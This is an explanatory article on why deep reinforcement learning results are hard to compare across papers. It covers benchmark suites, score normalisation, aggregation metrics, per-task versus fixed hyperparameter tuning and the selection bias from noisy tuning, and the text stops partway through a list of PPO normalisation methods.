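# Why Reported Deep Reinforcement Learning Results Are Hard to Compare: Per-Task Tuning and Fixed Hyperparameters

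## What does a score in a deep reinforcement learning paper stand for?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, using a numerical reward as feedback. In deep reinforcement learning, the program learns by training a neural network. Researchers compare methods mostly on simulated tasks, such as old video games and simulated robots. A typical paper sums up a method by its average score over a collection of tasks. Readers then rank methods by that score, often across papers from different groups and years.

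The ranking makes sense only if the scores measure the same thing, and often they do not. Two groups may have tuned the same method to the tasks with very different amounts of care, trained it for a different number of runs, or averaged the results differently. Following a score from the simulator to the printed table shows where these differences enter.

### One task, one training run

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated walker, a flat two-legged figure that can move forwards, backwards, up and down but not sideways. At each time step the agent (the learning program) receives 24 numbers about the body's position and motion and outputs six numbers between −1 and 1, which drive the joints. A physics simulator computes what happens next and returns a reward between 0 and 1. In the first of the walker's three tasks, "stand", the reward depends on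 keeping the torso upright and at a minimum height. The other two, "walk" and "run", add a component for forward speed.

The policy, here a neural network, is the agent's rule for turning observations into actions. An episode is one attempt at the task and always lasts 1,000 steps in this suite. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so every return in the suite lies between 0 and 1,000. A return of 950 means near-perfect behaviour almost throughout. A return of 300 is harder to interpret, because the body could have walked well for a third of the episode or shuffled badly for all of it.

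A training run starts from a network with random weights, so at first the walker twitches and collapses. The agent gathers experience, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high returns more likely, and this repeats for a fixed number of steps. The run's learning curve plots episode returns against steps. Researchers reduce that curve to one number in different ways. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) averages the return over 100 test episodes after training ends. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) averages it over the whole of training, so a method that learns early scores higher than one that reaches the same level late.

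Chance plays a large part in a score. The agent's initial weights are random, and so are many of the actions it tries and the positions it starts from. The random seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so a run with a new seed has a different outcome. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained identically configured agents 100 times on each of 59 tasks. On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, about 30% of the runs with the popular algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) failed. Researchers therefore train several runs per task and average the scores, though Agarwal and colleagues put the usual number of runs at only three to ten.

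### Hyperparameters

Before training starts, the researcher fixes a number of values that the algorithm does not learn for itself. These are its hyperparameters, and one complete choice of values for all of them is a hyperparameter setting. Three examples give the flavour:

- The learning rate sets how far each update moves the network's weights. If it is too small, the walker barely improves before the steps run out. If it is too large, one update can wreck what earlier updates built.
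- The discount factor, written γ, sets how much later rewards count during training. A reward k steps ahead has weight γ^k. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, and with γ = 0.9 it keeps about 0.003%. The return that papers print usually has no discount, so the agent trains on one quantity and the table reports another.
- Exploration strength sets how often the agent tries something other than what currently looks best. In the simplest scheme it takes a random action with probability ε.

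Q-learning, a classic algorithm from 1989, has just these three. Adkins and colleagues counted the hyperparameters of later algorithms and found a steep rise:

| Algorithm | Year | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1989 | 3 |
| DQN | 2013 | 16 |
| Rainbow | 2017 | 25 |
| PPO | 2017 | 24 |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 34 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 41 |

Much of the growth comes from new methods adding hyperparameters to those of the methods they build on. DQN, the deep network version of Q-learning that made the field well known through its results on Atari games, has 16. A later refinement, which replays some past experiences more often than others, added four, and Rainbow added five more. These numbers are a little rough because Adkins and colleagues took some from tables in the original papers and others from the documentation of popular software. The counts also leave out settings for the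 network's shape, such as its number of layers.

The number of possible settings grows much faster than the number of hyperparameters. Adkins and colleagues tried five values for each of four PPO hyperparameters, which makes 5⁴ = 625 settings. Five values for each of Rainbow's 25 hyperparameters would make about 3 × 10¹⁷. Nobody searches all of these settings, so every published score rests on a partial search or on values inherited from someone else. The inherited values also differ between kinds of task. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) compares Rainbow, a common choice for Atari, with TD3, a common choice for simulated robots. Both use a discount factor of 0.99, but TD3's learning rate is 16 times Rainbow's, and Rainbow takes 20,000 random steps before learning starts, while TD3 takes 1,000. Some papers choose one setting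 for all their tasks, and others choose a new one for each task.

### The benchmark suites

A benchmark suite is a fixed collection of tasks on which researchers compare methods. The Atari benchmark began with *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced an interface to hundreds of Atari 2600 games as a test of general agents. The standard set today has 57 games. A popular smaller version, Atari 100k, has 26 games and allows 100,000 steps on each, or two to three hours of play, compared with 200 million frames in the full benchmark.

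Gym MuJoCo takes its name from OpenAI's Gym library and the MuJoCo physics engine. Gym's maintained successor, *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), has eleven MuJoCo robot tasks, of which the best known are HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. By convention, the developers raise a task's version number whenever they change its behaviour, so two versions of Hopper are strictly speaking different tasks.

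The DeepMind Control Suite is the home of the walker above. Its tasks range from a single pendulum to a humanoid with 56 joints.

In all of these the agent learns by acting. In offline reinforcement learning it learns from a fixed dataset of past behaviour, with no new interaction, and the simulator is used only to evaluate the finished policy. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) is the suite that most offline papers use. For HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d it offers several datasets of different quality, among them "random" (from an untrained policy), "medium" (a million steps from a partly trained policy) and "medium-expert" (an equal mix of expert and weaker data). Other datasets come from human demonstrators or hand-written controllers. The software D4RL depends on is no longer maintained. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) regenerated its tasks on current software as part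 of *Minari*, a library of 338 datasets, and they warn that the new data is not identical to the old.

Papers can name the same suite but test on different tasks. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) covers 56 Atari games because its software lacked Surround. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 27 tasks from the Control Suite, while *V-Simba* (2026) uses 18, leaving out the easy ones. Even for the same method, an average over 18 medium and hard tasks will tend to be lower than one that includes easy tasks.

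### From raw returns to a table entry

Raw returns from different tasks do not average well. In the experiments of Adkins and colleagues, PPO at its best settings earned an average return of about 2,312 on HalfCheetah and 33 on Swimmer. A plain mean of the two would hardly register whether the agent could swim. Papers therefore rescale each task's score between two reference points:

normalised score = (score − random) / (reference − random)

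Here "random" is the return of a policy that acts at random, and "reference" is the return of a competent performer. A policy that matches random play gets 0 and one that matches the reference gets 1. On Atari the reference comes from a professional human player. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives the usual values for the game Breakout as 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human. If three runs on Breakout score 10.0, 14.0 and 24.3, their average is 16.1 and the normalised score is (16.1 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 0.50, halfway between random play and the human.

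The choice of reference varies by suite and by author. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) divides Control Suite returns by 1,000, while *ANO* (2026) uses TD3's scores as the reference on MuJoCo tasks. Even on Atari, papers use more than one table of human scores. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) lists 1.6 and 27.9 for Breakout, and with those values the same raw score of 16.1 normalizes to 0.55.

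Offline papers multiply the normalized score by 100, so 100 stands for an expert policy. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists D4RL's reference returns for HalfCheetah as −280.18 for a random policy and 12,135 for an expert, so a return of 5,927 gives a score of 50. Minari's own MuJoCo datasets use a stronger expert, whose return on HalfCheetah is 1.34 times that of D4RL's expert. If the random policy's return were unchanged, the same 5,927 would give a score of about 38. Younis and colleagues state that scores on the two scales are not directly comparable.

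The last step is to combine scores across tasks. The table below lists the usual reference scores for five Atari games, along with invented raw scores for an imaginary method.

| Game | Raw score | Random | Human | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 488.3 | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 0.01 |
| Alien | 917.8 | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 0.10 |
| Breakout | 16.1 | 1.7 | 30.5 | 0.50 |
| Pong | 7.54 | −20.7 | 14.6 | 0.80 |
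| Boxing | 48.1 | 0.1 | 12.1 | 4.00 |

Agarwal and colleagues set out the common ways of turning such a column into one number. Let M be the number of tasks and N the number of runs on each, let x(m,n) be the normalised score of run n on task m, and let x̄(m) be the average of task m's runs. Then:

- Mean = [x̄(1) + … + x̄(M)] / M
- Median = the middle value of x̄(1), …, x̄(M) in order of size
- Interquartile mean (IQM) = the mean of the middle half of all M × N scores, after the lowest quarter and the highest quarter drop out
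- Optimality gap = the average of max(0, 1 − x(m,n)) over all M × N scores

The optimality gap measures how far scores fall short of a target, here 1. A lower gap is better, and a score above the target counts the same as a score equal to it.

If each of the five normalised scores comes from one run, the mean is 5.41 / 5 = 1.08 and the median is 0.50. The IQM drops a quarter of the scores from each end. A quarter of five is 1.25, which rounds down to one, leaving 0.10, 0.50 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.47. The shortfalls from 1 are 0.99, 0.90, 0.50, 0.20 and 0, so the optimality gap, which is their mean, is 0.52. The imaginary method is slightly better than a human by the mean but about half as good by the median or the IQM, entirely because of its Boxing score.

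When each task has several runs, the mean and median use task averages, whereas the IQM pools the individual runs before trimming. On Atari 100k with five runs per game, the IQM averages the middle 65 of 130 scores, so it can include some of a game's runs and exclude others.

### Same method, same suite, different average

Published scores for the same method differ in practice. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed that researchers had come to evaluate agents on Atari in many different ways. Agarwal and colleagues later trained five published methods 100 times on each of the 26 games of Atari 100k. They found that the medians in the original papers, which were based on 5 to 20 runs, severely over- or underestimated what the methods score on average.

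The same problem affects offline results. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared algorithms on Minari twice, once with the original code and the published or closest available hyperparameters, and once after extensive tuning. On the 49 datasets common to both comparisons, IQL (implicit Q-learning) overtook BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) after tuning, by both IQM and optimality gap. They also note that researchers sometimes copy scores from older papers that used a different version of the task.

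If one paper lists IQL at 0.47 on Minari and another lists it at 0.62, the gap could come from the hyperparameters, the seeds, the reference scores, the choice of datasets or the averaging rule. A reader cannot tell which from the tables alone.

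## In what ways do papers choose hyperparameters, and what does each way measure?

Researchers choose hyperparameters in at least six ways, and a table of averages does not show which one they used. The ways differ in how much freedom the researcher has, from picking a new setting for every task to picking none.

### Six practices, from most freedom to least

In per-task tuning, the researcher tries many settings on each task, keeps the best one for that task, and averages the resulting scores. *A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a comparison of ways to encode rotations for robot control, tunes this way on every task except some robot-arm tasks, where it keeps settings from earlier work. It searches with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to pick the next setting to try. One simple rotation task has separate settings for the sparse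 and dense versions of its reward. The average measures how well a method can do when it is tuned separately for each task.

Per-domain tuning uses one setting for a family of related tasks. In *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching*, Li and Levine (2026) tested an offline method on 50 tasks, five from each of ten domains in OGBench, a suite that includes mazes, puzzles and object-moving tasks. For every method and domain, they ran all the settings in a fixed range on two of the five tasks, with four seeds each, and kept the setting with the best combined score. They then trained with that setting on all five tasks, using 12 new seeds. Each method therefore had at most ten settings for the 50 tasks, and 30 of the tasks did not influence the choice. Li and Levine also kept the number of tuning runs similar between methods by searching a coarser range for methods with several hyperparameters to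 tune.

A stricter rule allows a single setting for the whole suite, namely the one with the best average over all the tasks. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this rule into a procedure:

1. Run every setting on every task a few times, for example three.
2. Put the scores on a common scale. On each task, a run's score becomes the fraction of all recorded runs, from every method and setting, that did worse.
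3. Average each setting's scores over the tasks and keep the best setting.
4. Train with that setting many more times on every task, for example 100, and report only the new runs.

A paper can choose the single hyperparameter setting with the best average score across all tasks. One study used this procedure to settle an old argument over whether DDPG, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm for simulated robots, explores better when the random noise added to each action is similar to the previous noise or unrelated to it. The study tested 36 settings on 28 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with three tuning runs per task, so each setting's average came from 84 runs. The final evaluation took 840 runs, and the two kinds of noise performed about equally well. A score from this procedure measures how well a method performs when one setting has to serve every task.

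Atari papers have traditionally tuned hyperparameters on a few games and reported results on all of them. Patterson and colleagues trace this practice to *The Arcade Learning Environment*, which proposed tuning on five games. *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) followed it when reporting DQN's results on 49 Atari games. Its hyperparameters came from an informal search on five games, including Pong and Breakout, because a systematic grid search would have required too much computation. The same values were then used for every game. The average over all 49 games therefore includes the five used for tuning, and only the other 44 show how well the hyperparameters work on new tasks.

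Hyperparameters chosen on some tasks can perform poorly on others. Patterson and colleagues picked two of six small control tasks at random, gave every setting 100 runs on each, and evaluated each algorithm's best setting on all six. They simulated this 10,000 times, and the ranking of their four algorithms varied widely between simulations. For DQN, a setting chosen on other tasks was likely to do worse than random actions on Lunar Lander. When they used all six tasks to choose settings, three runs per setting were enough to get the overall ranking right in every simulation.

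Many papers run their baselines with the default hyperparameters that come with the code instead of searching for better ones. *R2R2* (2026), a paper on learning more from each piece of stored experience, uses the defaults from each baseline's original implementation, apart from some common settings, and keeps every value fixed across 11 simulated-robot tasks. Defaults are still tuned, because somebody chose them earlier on some set of tasks. The score measures what a user gets without changing anything, if the user's tasks resemble the ones used to choose the defaults.

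The sixth practice is to draw a new random hyperparameter setting for each run, as Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) did in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. The average score estimates what a method is likely to score for someone who has no idea how to set its hyperparameters.

Papers often mix these practices. Adkins and colleagues say many published results rely on default values plus some informal hand-tuning of influential hyperparameters such as the learning rate. Sometimes the mixture is deliberate, as in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026). Oren, Vadocz and colleagues added a new update rule with two hyperparameters to several existing algorithms, and tuned those two in the way customary for each algorithm. They tuned per dataset for ReBRAC, an offline algorithm that researchers usually tune that way. For SAC (soft actor-critic), which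 normally uses one setting for all tasks, they searched on some of ten Control Suite tasks and used the best setting on all ten. For a set of 20 small grid worlds, they chose one setting using all 20 and then repeated the experiment with 100 seeds.

Within each experiment this keeps the baseline and its modified version on nearly equal terms, although only the modified version had two extra values tuned. Oren and colleagues also repeated the offline comparison with one pair of values for all four datasets. The mean score fell only from 65.7 to 65.5, because three of the four datasets already used that pair. Plain ReBRAC scored 58.4. ReBRAC's other hyperparameters still differed between datasets, so even this version used only partly fixed hyperparameters.

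### The mean of the maxima and the maximum of the means

Adkins and colleagues put the two main practices into formulas. Let s(h, m) be the normalised score of setting h on task m, averaged over runs, and let there be M tasks. Then:

- Per-task score: P = (1/M) × Σₘ maxₕ s(h, m)
- Fixed-setting score: F = maxₕ [(1/M) × Σₘ s(h, m)]
- Hyperparameter sensitivity = P − F

P takes the best setting's score on each task and then averages over the tasks, while F averages each setting's score over the tasks and then takes the highest average. Adkins and colleagues normalised the scores on each task by pooling all the results they had on it and setting the 5th percentile to 0 and the 95th to 1.

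Sensitivity cannot be negative if both scores come from the same grid of settings and the same runs. The per-task search on any task m includes the best fixed setting, h*, so s(h*, m) ≤ maxₕ s(h, m). Averaging both sides over the M tasks gives F ≤ P. The two are equal only when h* is the best setting, or ties for best, on every task.

That rarely happens, because the hyperparameters that matter vary. Omi and colleagues found that most offline algorithms are sensitive mainly to one to three hyperparameters, but often to different ones on different datasets.

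By the same reasoning, with the same grid and scores, per-domain tuning gives a result between F and P. A setting chosen on a few tasks cannot score above F on the full suite. Neither can the average over randomly drawn settings, since an average never exceeds the maximum.

The proof fails when the searches differ. A researcher who tries five values per task and 500 values for the fixed setting may well find F above P. It can also fail when the final scores come from fresh runs, because a per-task choice based on a few noisy runs may be a poor one.

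### One pair of methods, two rankings

Suppose methods A and B each have three settings, and that the scores below are exact.

| Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.467 |
| A, second | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.467 |
| A, third | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| B, first | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.667 |
| B, second | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.617 |
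| B, third | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.633 |

Per-task tuning picks 0.90, 0.90 and 0.50 for A, which gives 0.767. For B it picks 0.75, 0.75 and 0.60, which gives 0.700. A fixed setting gives A 0.500, from its mediocre third setting, and B 0.667. A's sensitivity is therefore 0.267 and B's is 0.033. The practices from the first part of this section give the following averages:

| Practice | A | B | A's lead |
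|---|---|---|---|
| Both per task | 0.767 | 0.700 | +0.067 |
| Both fixed, best over all three tasks | 0.500 | 0.667 | −0.167 |
| Both fixed, best over tasks 1 and 2 only | 0.467 | 0.667 | −0.200 |
| Both random, each setting equally likely | 0.478 | 0.639 | −0.161 |
| A per task, B fixed | 0.767 | 0.667 | +0.100 |
| A fixed, B per task | 0.500 | 0.700 | −0.200 |

A is better for someone who can tune on every task, and B is better for everyone else. The first two rows are both valid, and a paper that printed both would give readers useful information about each method.

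The fifth row is harder to defend. It gives A a lead of 0.100, half as much again as A has when both methods get per-task tuning. The extra 0.033 is exactly B's sensitivity. This holds in general, since

P(A) − F(B) = [P(A) − P(B)] + [P(B) − F(B)].

The second bracket is never negative, so tuning one method per task while holding the other fixed can only favour the tuned method, most of all when the baseline is sensitive to its hyperparameters.

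Some papers tune hyperparameters for some methods and reuse published values for others. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using Optuna, an automatic tuning tool, to tune the agents that its method builds on, and its notation allows for different values in each of its three environments. It ran three competing methods, which train directly on the fairness objective, with the hyperparameters that their original authors had published. Those values may be good, but nobody tuned them again for these experiments.

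Baselines can also get more per-task tuning than the new method. In *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026), the baselines use published settings for each task where they exist, and otherwise settings from a per-task search. The new method uses one set of defaults for 14 tasks with discrete actions, and per-task values for some hyperparameters on four tasks with continuous actions. On the 14 tasks, any bias from per-task tuning is probably against the new method.

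Sensitivity depends on the grid, the normalisation and the tasks, as Adkins and colleagues acknowledge. If we add three easy tasks on which all of A's settings score 0.90, A's per-task score becomes 0.833 and its fixed-setting score 0.700, so its sensitivity halves to 0.133 although A hasn't changed. Rescaling by percentiles partly counteracts this because it magnifies small differences on easy tasks.

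### How much the best of many noisy scores overstates

The scores above were exact, but real scores are noisy. A researcher who keeps the highest of many noisy scores will tend to keep one that is high partly by luck. This is selection bias, and we can calculate its size with a simple model.

Take K settings that are all equally good, with true score μ. Give each one n runs, and let the runs scatter around μ independently, in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. The average of n runs then has standard deviation σ/√n. The researcher reports the highest of the K averages, and its expected value is

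μ + e(K) × σ/√n,

where e(K) is the expected value of the largest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. All K draws fall below a value z with probability G(z)^K, where G is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating gives the density of the largest draw, K × G(z)^(K−1) × g(z), where g is the normal density. Integrating z times this density over all z gives e(K).

Patterson and colleagues tried 48 settings for DQN on their small control tasks, combining eight learning rates, two sizes for the store of past experience, and three update intervals. For K = 48, e(K) is about 2.23. The table shows the overstatement in units of σ.

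| Settings tried | e(K) | 3 runs each | 10 runs each | 30 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 48 | 2.23 | 1.29 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 625 | 3.10 | 1.79 | 0.98 | 0.57 |

With 48 settings, the best average overstates the true mean by about 0.4σ with 30 runs per setting and about 1.3σ with three, where σ is the standard deviation across runs. Going from 48 settings to 625 raises this bias by only about 40%, so the number of runs matters more than the number of settings.

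If the suite has six tasks with equal noise, per-task tuning makes six separate choices and overstates each score by 1.3σ. Averaging the six scores does not reduce this bias, because all the errors are upward. A researcher looking for one fixed setting averages over the six tasks before choosing. Each setting's average then rests on 18 runs instead of three, and the bias falls to 2.23σ/√18, or about 0.5σ.

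If σ is 0.10 on the normalised scale, three-run tuning adds about 0.13 to a per-task average, which is more than A's lead in the mixed comparison. It also produces apparent sensitivity where there is none. All 48 settings in the model are equally good, so the true sensitivity is zero, yet P exceeds F by about 0.76σ. Adkins and colleagues gave each of their 625 settings 200 runs per task, which reduces the per-task bias to at most about 0.2σ in this model.

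In the model, all settings are equally good and have independent noise of equal size. If one setting is clearly better, it is usually chosen for that reason, and the bias shrinks. If some settings are noisier than others, the chosen setting is more often a noisy one. If all settings share the same seeds, some of the noise may be common to all of them, and that part does not affect the choice.

The overstatement can be just as large when returns are not normally distributed. When Patterson and colleagues ran DQN 250 times with default values on Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, about 70% of the runs clustered around a return of 20 and 30% around 250, giving a true mean of about 89. If all 48 settings behaved this way, then in about 73% of searches with three runs per setting, at least one setting would return about 250 in all three runs. The expected winning score would be about 229, which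 overstates the true mean by 1.3σ, as in the normal case.

To remove the overstatement, researchers can discard the tuning scores and train the chosen setting again on new seeds, as Li and Levine did with their 12 and as the fourth step of the procedure above requires. The chosen setting may still be a poor one, however. Patterson and colleagues measured how much worse the setting picked from a few runs performs than the truly best one. With ten or fewer seeds, the gap was several times larger for per-task tuning than for a single setting chosen over the whole suite.

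### Random settings instead of tuned ones

Jordan and colleagues object to tuning first and reporting afterwards, even when the final runs use new seeds. Their first objection is that the final score doesn't reflect how much tuning was needed. They imagine an algorithm that treats every weight of its policy as a hyperparameter. Tuning would then do all the learning, and the algorithm would look optimal after a single run. Ordinary tuning does this to a lesser degree, because it supplies knowledge about the task, such as how much exploration it needs, and the resulting performance is attributed to the algorithm.

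Their second complaint is that error bars computed from the final runs reflect random variation in those runs but not in the search. Repeating the whole study might produce a different setting and a score well outside the reported interval. An earlier proposal by Dabney (2014) dealt with both complaints by averaging over every step of the search and repeating the search many times, but a search with N steps takes N training runs to produce one data point.

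Jordan and colleagues ask which algorithms do well on many tasks with little or no tuning for each. They require each algorithm to be "complete", meaning that it needs nothing from the user except basic facts about the task, such as the number of possible actions. Any existing algorithm can be made complete by specifying a probability distribution over its hyperparameters. Each run then draws a setting from that distribution and trains with it. Every run counts towards the average, including those with bad settings, and the error bars include the uncertainty from drawing the settings at random.

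They tried this with 11 algorithms on 15 small tasks, running each algorithm 10,000 times on each task, or 1.65 million runs in all. Two algorithms came out well ahead, with aggregate scores of 0.46 and 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The third scored 0.16, and PPO was last with 0.05. Both leaders were classic methods with an add-on called Parl2, which adapts the learning rate during training so nobody has to set it. With good settings, all 11 algorithms came close to the best possible result, so a tuned comparison would have shown little difference between them. The distributions of scores show that the gap came from how often a random setting worked and how often training collapsed, which was rare with Parl2.

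The order below second place means little, because the 95% intervals of the other nine overlap heavily. The results are also limited evidence about PPO as people use it today, because Jordan and colleagues used linear models instead of neural networks on the tasks with continuous observations.

The number of runs required is one obstacle to using the method more widely. Jordan and colleagues recommend between 1,000 and 10,000 runs per algorithm and task, which is easy on a toy problem but infeasible for most deep reinforcement learning. Adkins and colleagues add that nobody tunes by drawing settings at random, so the average does not describe a practitioner's experience. Patterson and colleagues note that the experimenter also has to choose a sensible distribution to draw from. If the range of learning rates is too wide, most draws fail and every algorithm looks bad. If it is narrow and centred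 on good values, it brings back the tuning that the method was meant to exclude.

Jordan and colleagues partly intend this. They treat the distribution as part of the algorithm's definition, and they count finding a better one as a research contribution because it makes the algorithm easier to use. This reasoning works when the people who know an algorithm best supply its distribution, but less well when the proponents of a rival method choose the ranges for their baselines.

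## How much of a score depends on tuning for each task?

Two studies from 2024 measured how much a method's average score drops when it must use the same hyperparameters for every task. Patterson and colleagues used control problems small enough to run hundreds of times per setting, so they could determine the correct result and then count how often an experiment of ordinary size would get it wrong. Adkins and colleagues measured the hyperparameter sensitivity of PPO and several modified versions on simulated robots.

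### How often an ordinary experiment gets the order wrong

Patterson and colleagues compared four algorithms. DQN and DeepQ use neural networks and differ only in how they treat prediction errors. DeepQ squares every error, while DQN limits the influence of large ones. QLearning and ESARSA use tile coding instead of a network. They lay several overlapping grids over the observations and learn a weight for each cell. QLearning assumes that the agent will next take the action that looks best, while ESARSA averages over the actions it might take.

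The six tasks were Cartpole, Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm), Mountain Car (getting an underpowered car up a hill), Lunar Lander, and two small worlds with hazards, Cliff World and Puddle World. The team tried 48 settings for each neural-network algorithm and 72 for each tile-coding one, and ran every setting 250 times on every task, for a total of 360,000 runs. They treated the ranking of the four algorithms in this data as the true ranking.

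To simulate a paper, the researchers randomly drew a few stored runs per setting, picked each algorithm's best setting on a task, and ranked the algorithms. They repeated this 10,000 times. The table gives the share of simulated papers that ranked the algorithms incorrectly on each task.

| Task | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
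| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

Thirty runs per setting is far more than is practical for most papers, and the ranking of algorithms on Acrobot was still wrong more than a fifth of the time. A single swapped pair counts as an error, so some of these errors probably involve algorithms that are nearly tied. But a paper's main claim is often about one such pair, the new method and the best baseline.

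Patterson and colleagues instead propose the four-step procedure described earlier, the Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark, which picks one setting per algorithm from a small sweep over all tasks and re-evaluates it with many new runs. With three tuning runs per setting, it recovered the true overall order (ESARSA, QLearning, DeepQ, DQN) in all 10,000 simulations. The three-run sweep plus 250 evaluation runs for each chosen setting would take 1,762 hours of processor time, against 2,208 hours for per-task tuning with ten runs per setting. The time saving comes from the small sweep, which takes only about 660 hours. The evaluation takes the other 1,100, even though it runs only one setting per algorithm on each task.

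The table shows the order of the algorithms on each task, while the benchmark recovers the order of their averages over six tasks, which are less noisy. Patterson and colleagues say that conclusions about individual tasks are less consistent under their procedure, because three runs cannot support them. Finding the best algorithm on Acrobot still takes about 100 runs per setting.

The study also appears in the Reinforcement Learning Journal under the title *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

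### What a fixed setting costs

Patterson and colleagues then measured how much each algorithm's score dropped between the two practices. The per-task score used the setting that was best on each task over all 250 runs, and the fixed score used the setting that the benchmark picked from three runs. The drop was substantial and varied widely between simulations, reaching almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score on this scale is the share of recorded runs that did worse, so a drop of 0.4 could take an algorithm from beating 90% of runs to beating 50%.

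Some of the drop would happen even if a good compromise setting existed, because the settings were chosen using three noisy runs. The size of the grid also affects the drop. The tile-coding algorithms lost more than the neural networks, which Patterson and colleagues attribute to tile coding's larger grid of 72 settings per task, compared with 48 for the neural networks.

The averages hide a more serious failure on individual tasks. With per-task tuning, DeepQ looked reliable on all six tasks. With one setting for all of them, it did worse than a uniformly random policy on Cliff World and Lunar Lander, because the setting with the best average score did poorly on those two tasks. The four algorithms ranked in the same order under both practices in this example, so the ranking alone would not reveal the failure either.

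No single learning rate is a good compromise for DQN across the tasks Patterson and colleagues tested. They plotted its score against the learning rate on each task. On Acrobot, Cartpole and Mountain Car, three popular tasks, a wide range of learning rates works and the ranges overlap, so DQN looks easy to set up. Puddle World also has a wide range of good values, but hardly any of them are good for Cartpole. On Lunar Lander, the learning rate matters a lot even on that task alone. The usual sensitivity plot varies one hyperparameter on one task, so it can't show this lack of overlap between Puddle World and Cartpole.

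They also tried a more cautious rule, which picks the setting with the best score on its worst task. The results were very similar and slightly less variable.

### Tuning on two, three or four tasks out of six

The experiments described earlier, in which tuning on two tasks gave unstable rankings, used 100 runs per setting. With a more typical three runs, the ranking was correct in only about 40% of simulated papers, and most of the errors came from confusing QLearning with ESARSA. DQN's score on Lunar Lander varied so much that its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.98, where the maximum is 1, and Patterson and colleagues call such an evaluation "effectively useless".

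With three tuning tasks and 100 runs per setting, the simulations reliably separated DeepQ from DQN, but not QLearning from ESARSA. Using four tasks made the intervals on single tasks narrow enough to be usable, but still did not separate the top two. It also saved no runs, since four tasks with 100 runs each take 400 runs per setting, whereas all six tasks with three runs each take 18.

This evidence comes from four algorithms and six deliberately varied tasks. If tasks are closely related, it might be enough to tune on a few of them and use the same values for the rest, as Li and Levine did within each domain of OGBench. But the result suggests that the old Atari practice of tuning on five games is risky, because nobody can know beforehand whether the same values will suit the other games.

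### The exploration-noise test on 28 tasks

The benchmark's largest demonstration compared two kinds of noise for DDPG, which gave practically equal average scores on the DeepMind Control Suite. The original DDPG used Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, in which each value resembles the one before. Later papers switched to independent Gaussian noise and stated that this made no difference, but published no evidence.

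The grid of 36 settings combined three learning rates for the critic (the network that predicts future reward), three ratios between the policy's learning rate and the critic's, two ways of updating a slow-moving copy of the networks, and two noise sizes. Both versions of DDPG ended up with the same setting. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise did better on 10 of the 28 tasks, but by a large margin only on the walker's "run" task.

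Patterson and colleagues take the equal averages as settling the debate, and they do for a user who wants one setting for the whole suite. They concede that the gap on the walker task might result from the compromise setting, and finding out would require a separate search on that task. They also note that a laboratory with more computing power can game the benchmark by tuning its own method through several rounds of the procedure and running the baselines through only one.

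### PPO with six kinds of normalisation

Adkins and colleagues asked whether a family of popular modifications to PPO makes it easier to tune. PPO trains two networks, a policy (the actor) and a critic. The modifications rescale numbers inside the algorithm while it learns, which is separate from rescaling final scores. Reward sizes differ widely between tasks, so keeping the numbers inside the algorithm at a similar size might allow the same learning rates to work on every task.

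Three of the six modifications act on the advantage, the estimate of how much better an action turned out than the policy's average:

- Per-minibatch normalisation takes each small batch of training data, subtracts the mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation.
- Percentile scaling divides the advantage by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns.
- The version of percentile scaling in DreamerV3, an algorithm from 2023, puts a floor under that distance, so that a tiny spread cannot blow the advantage up.

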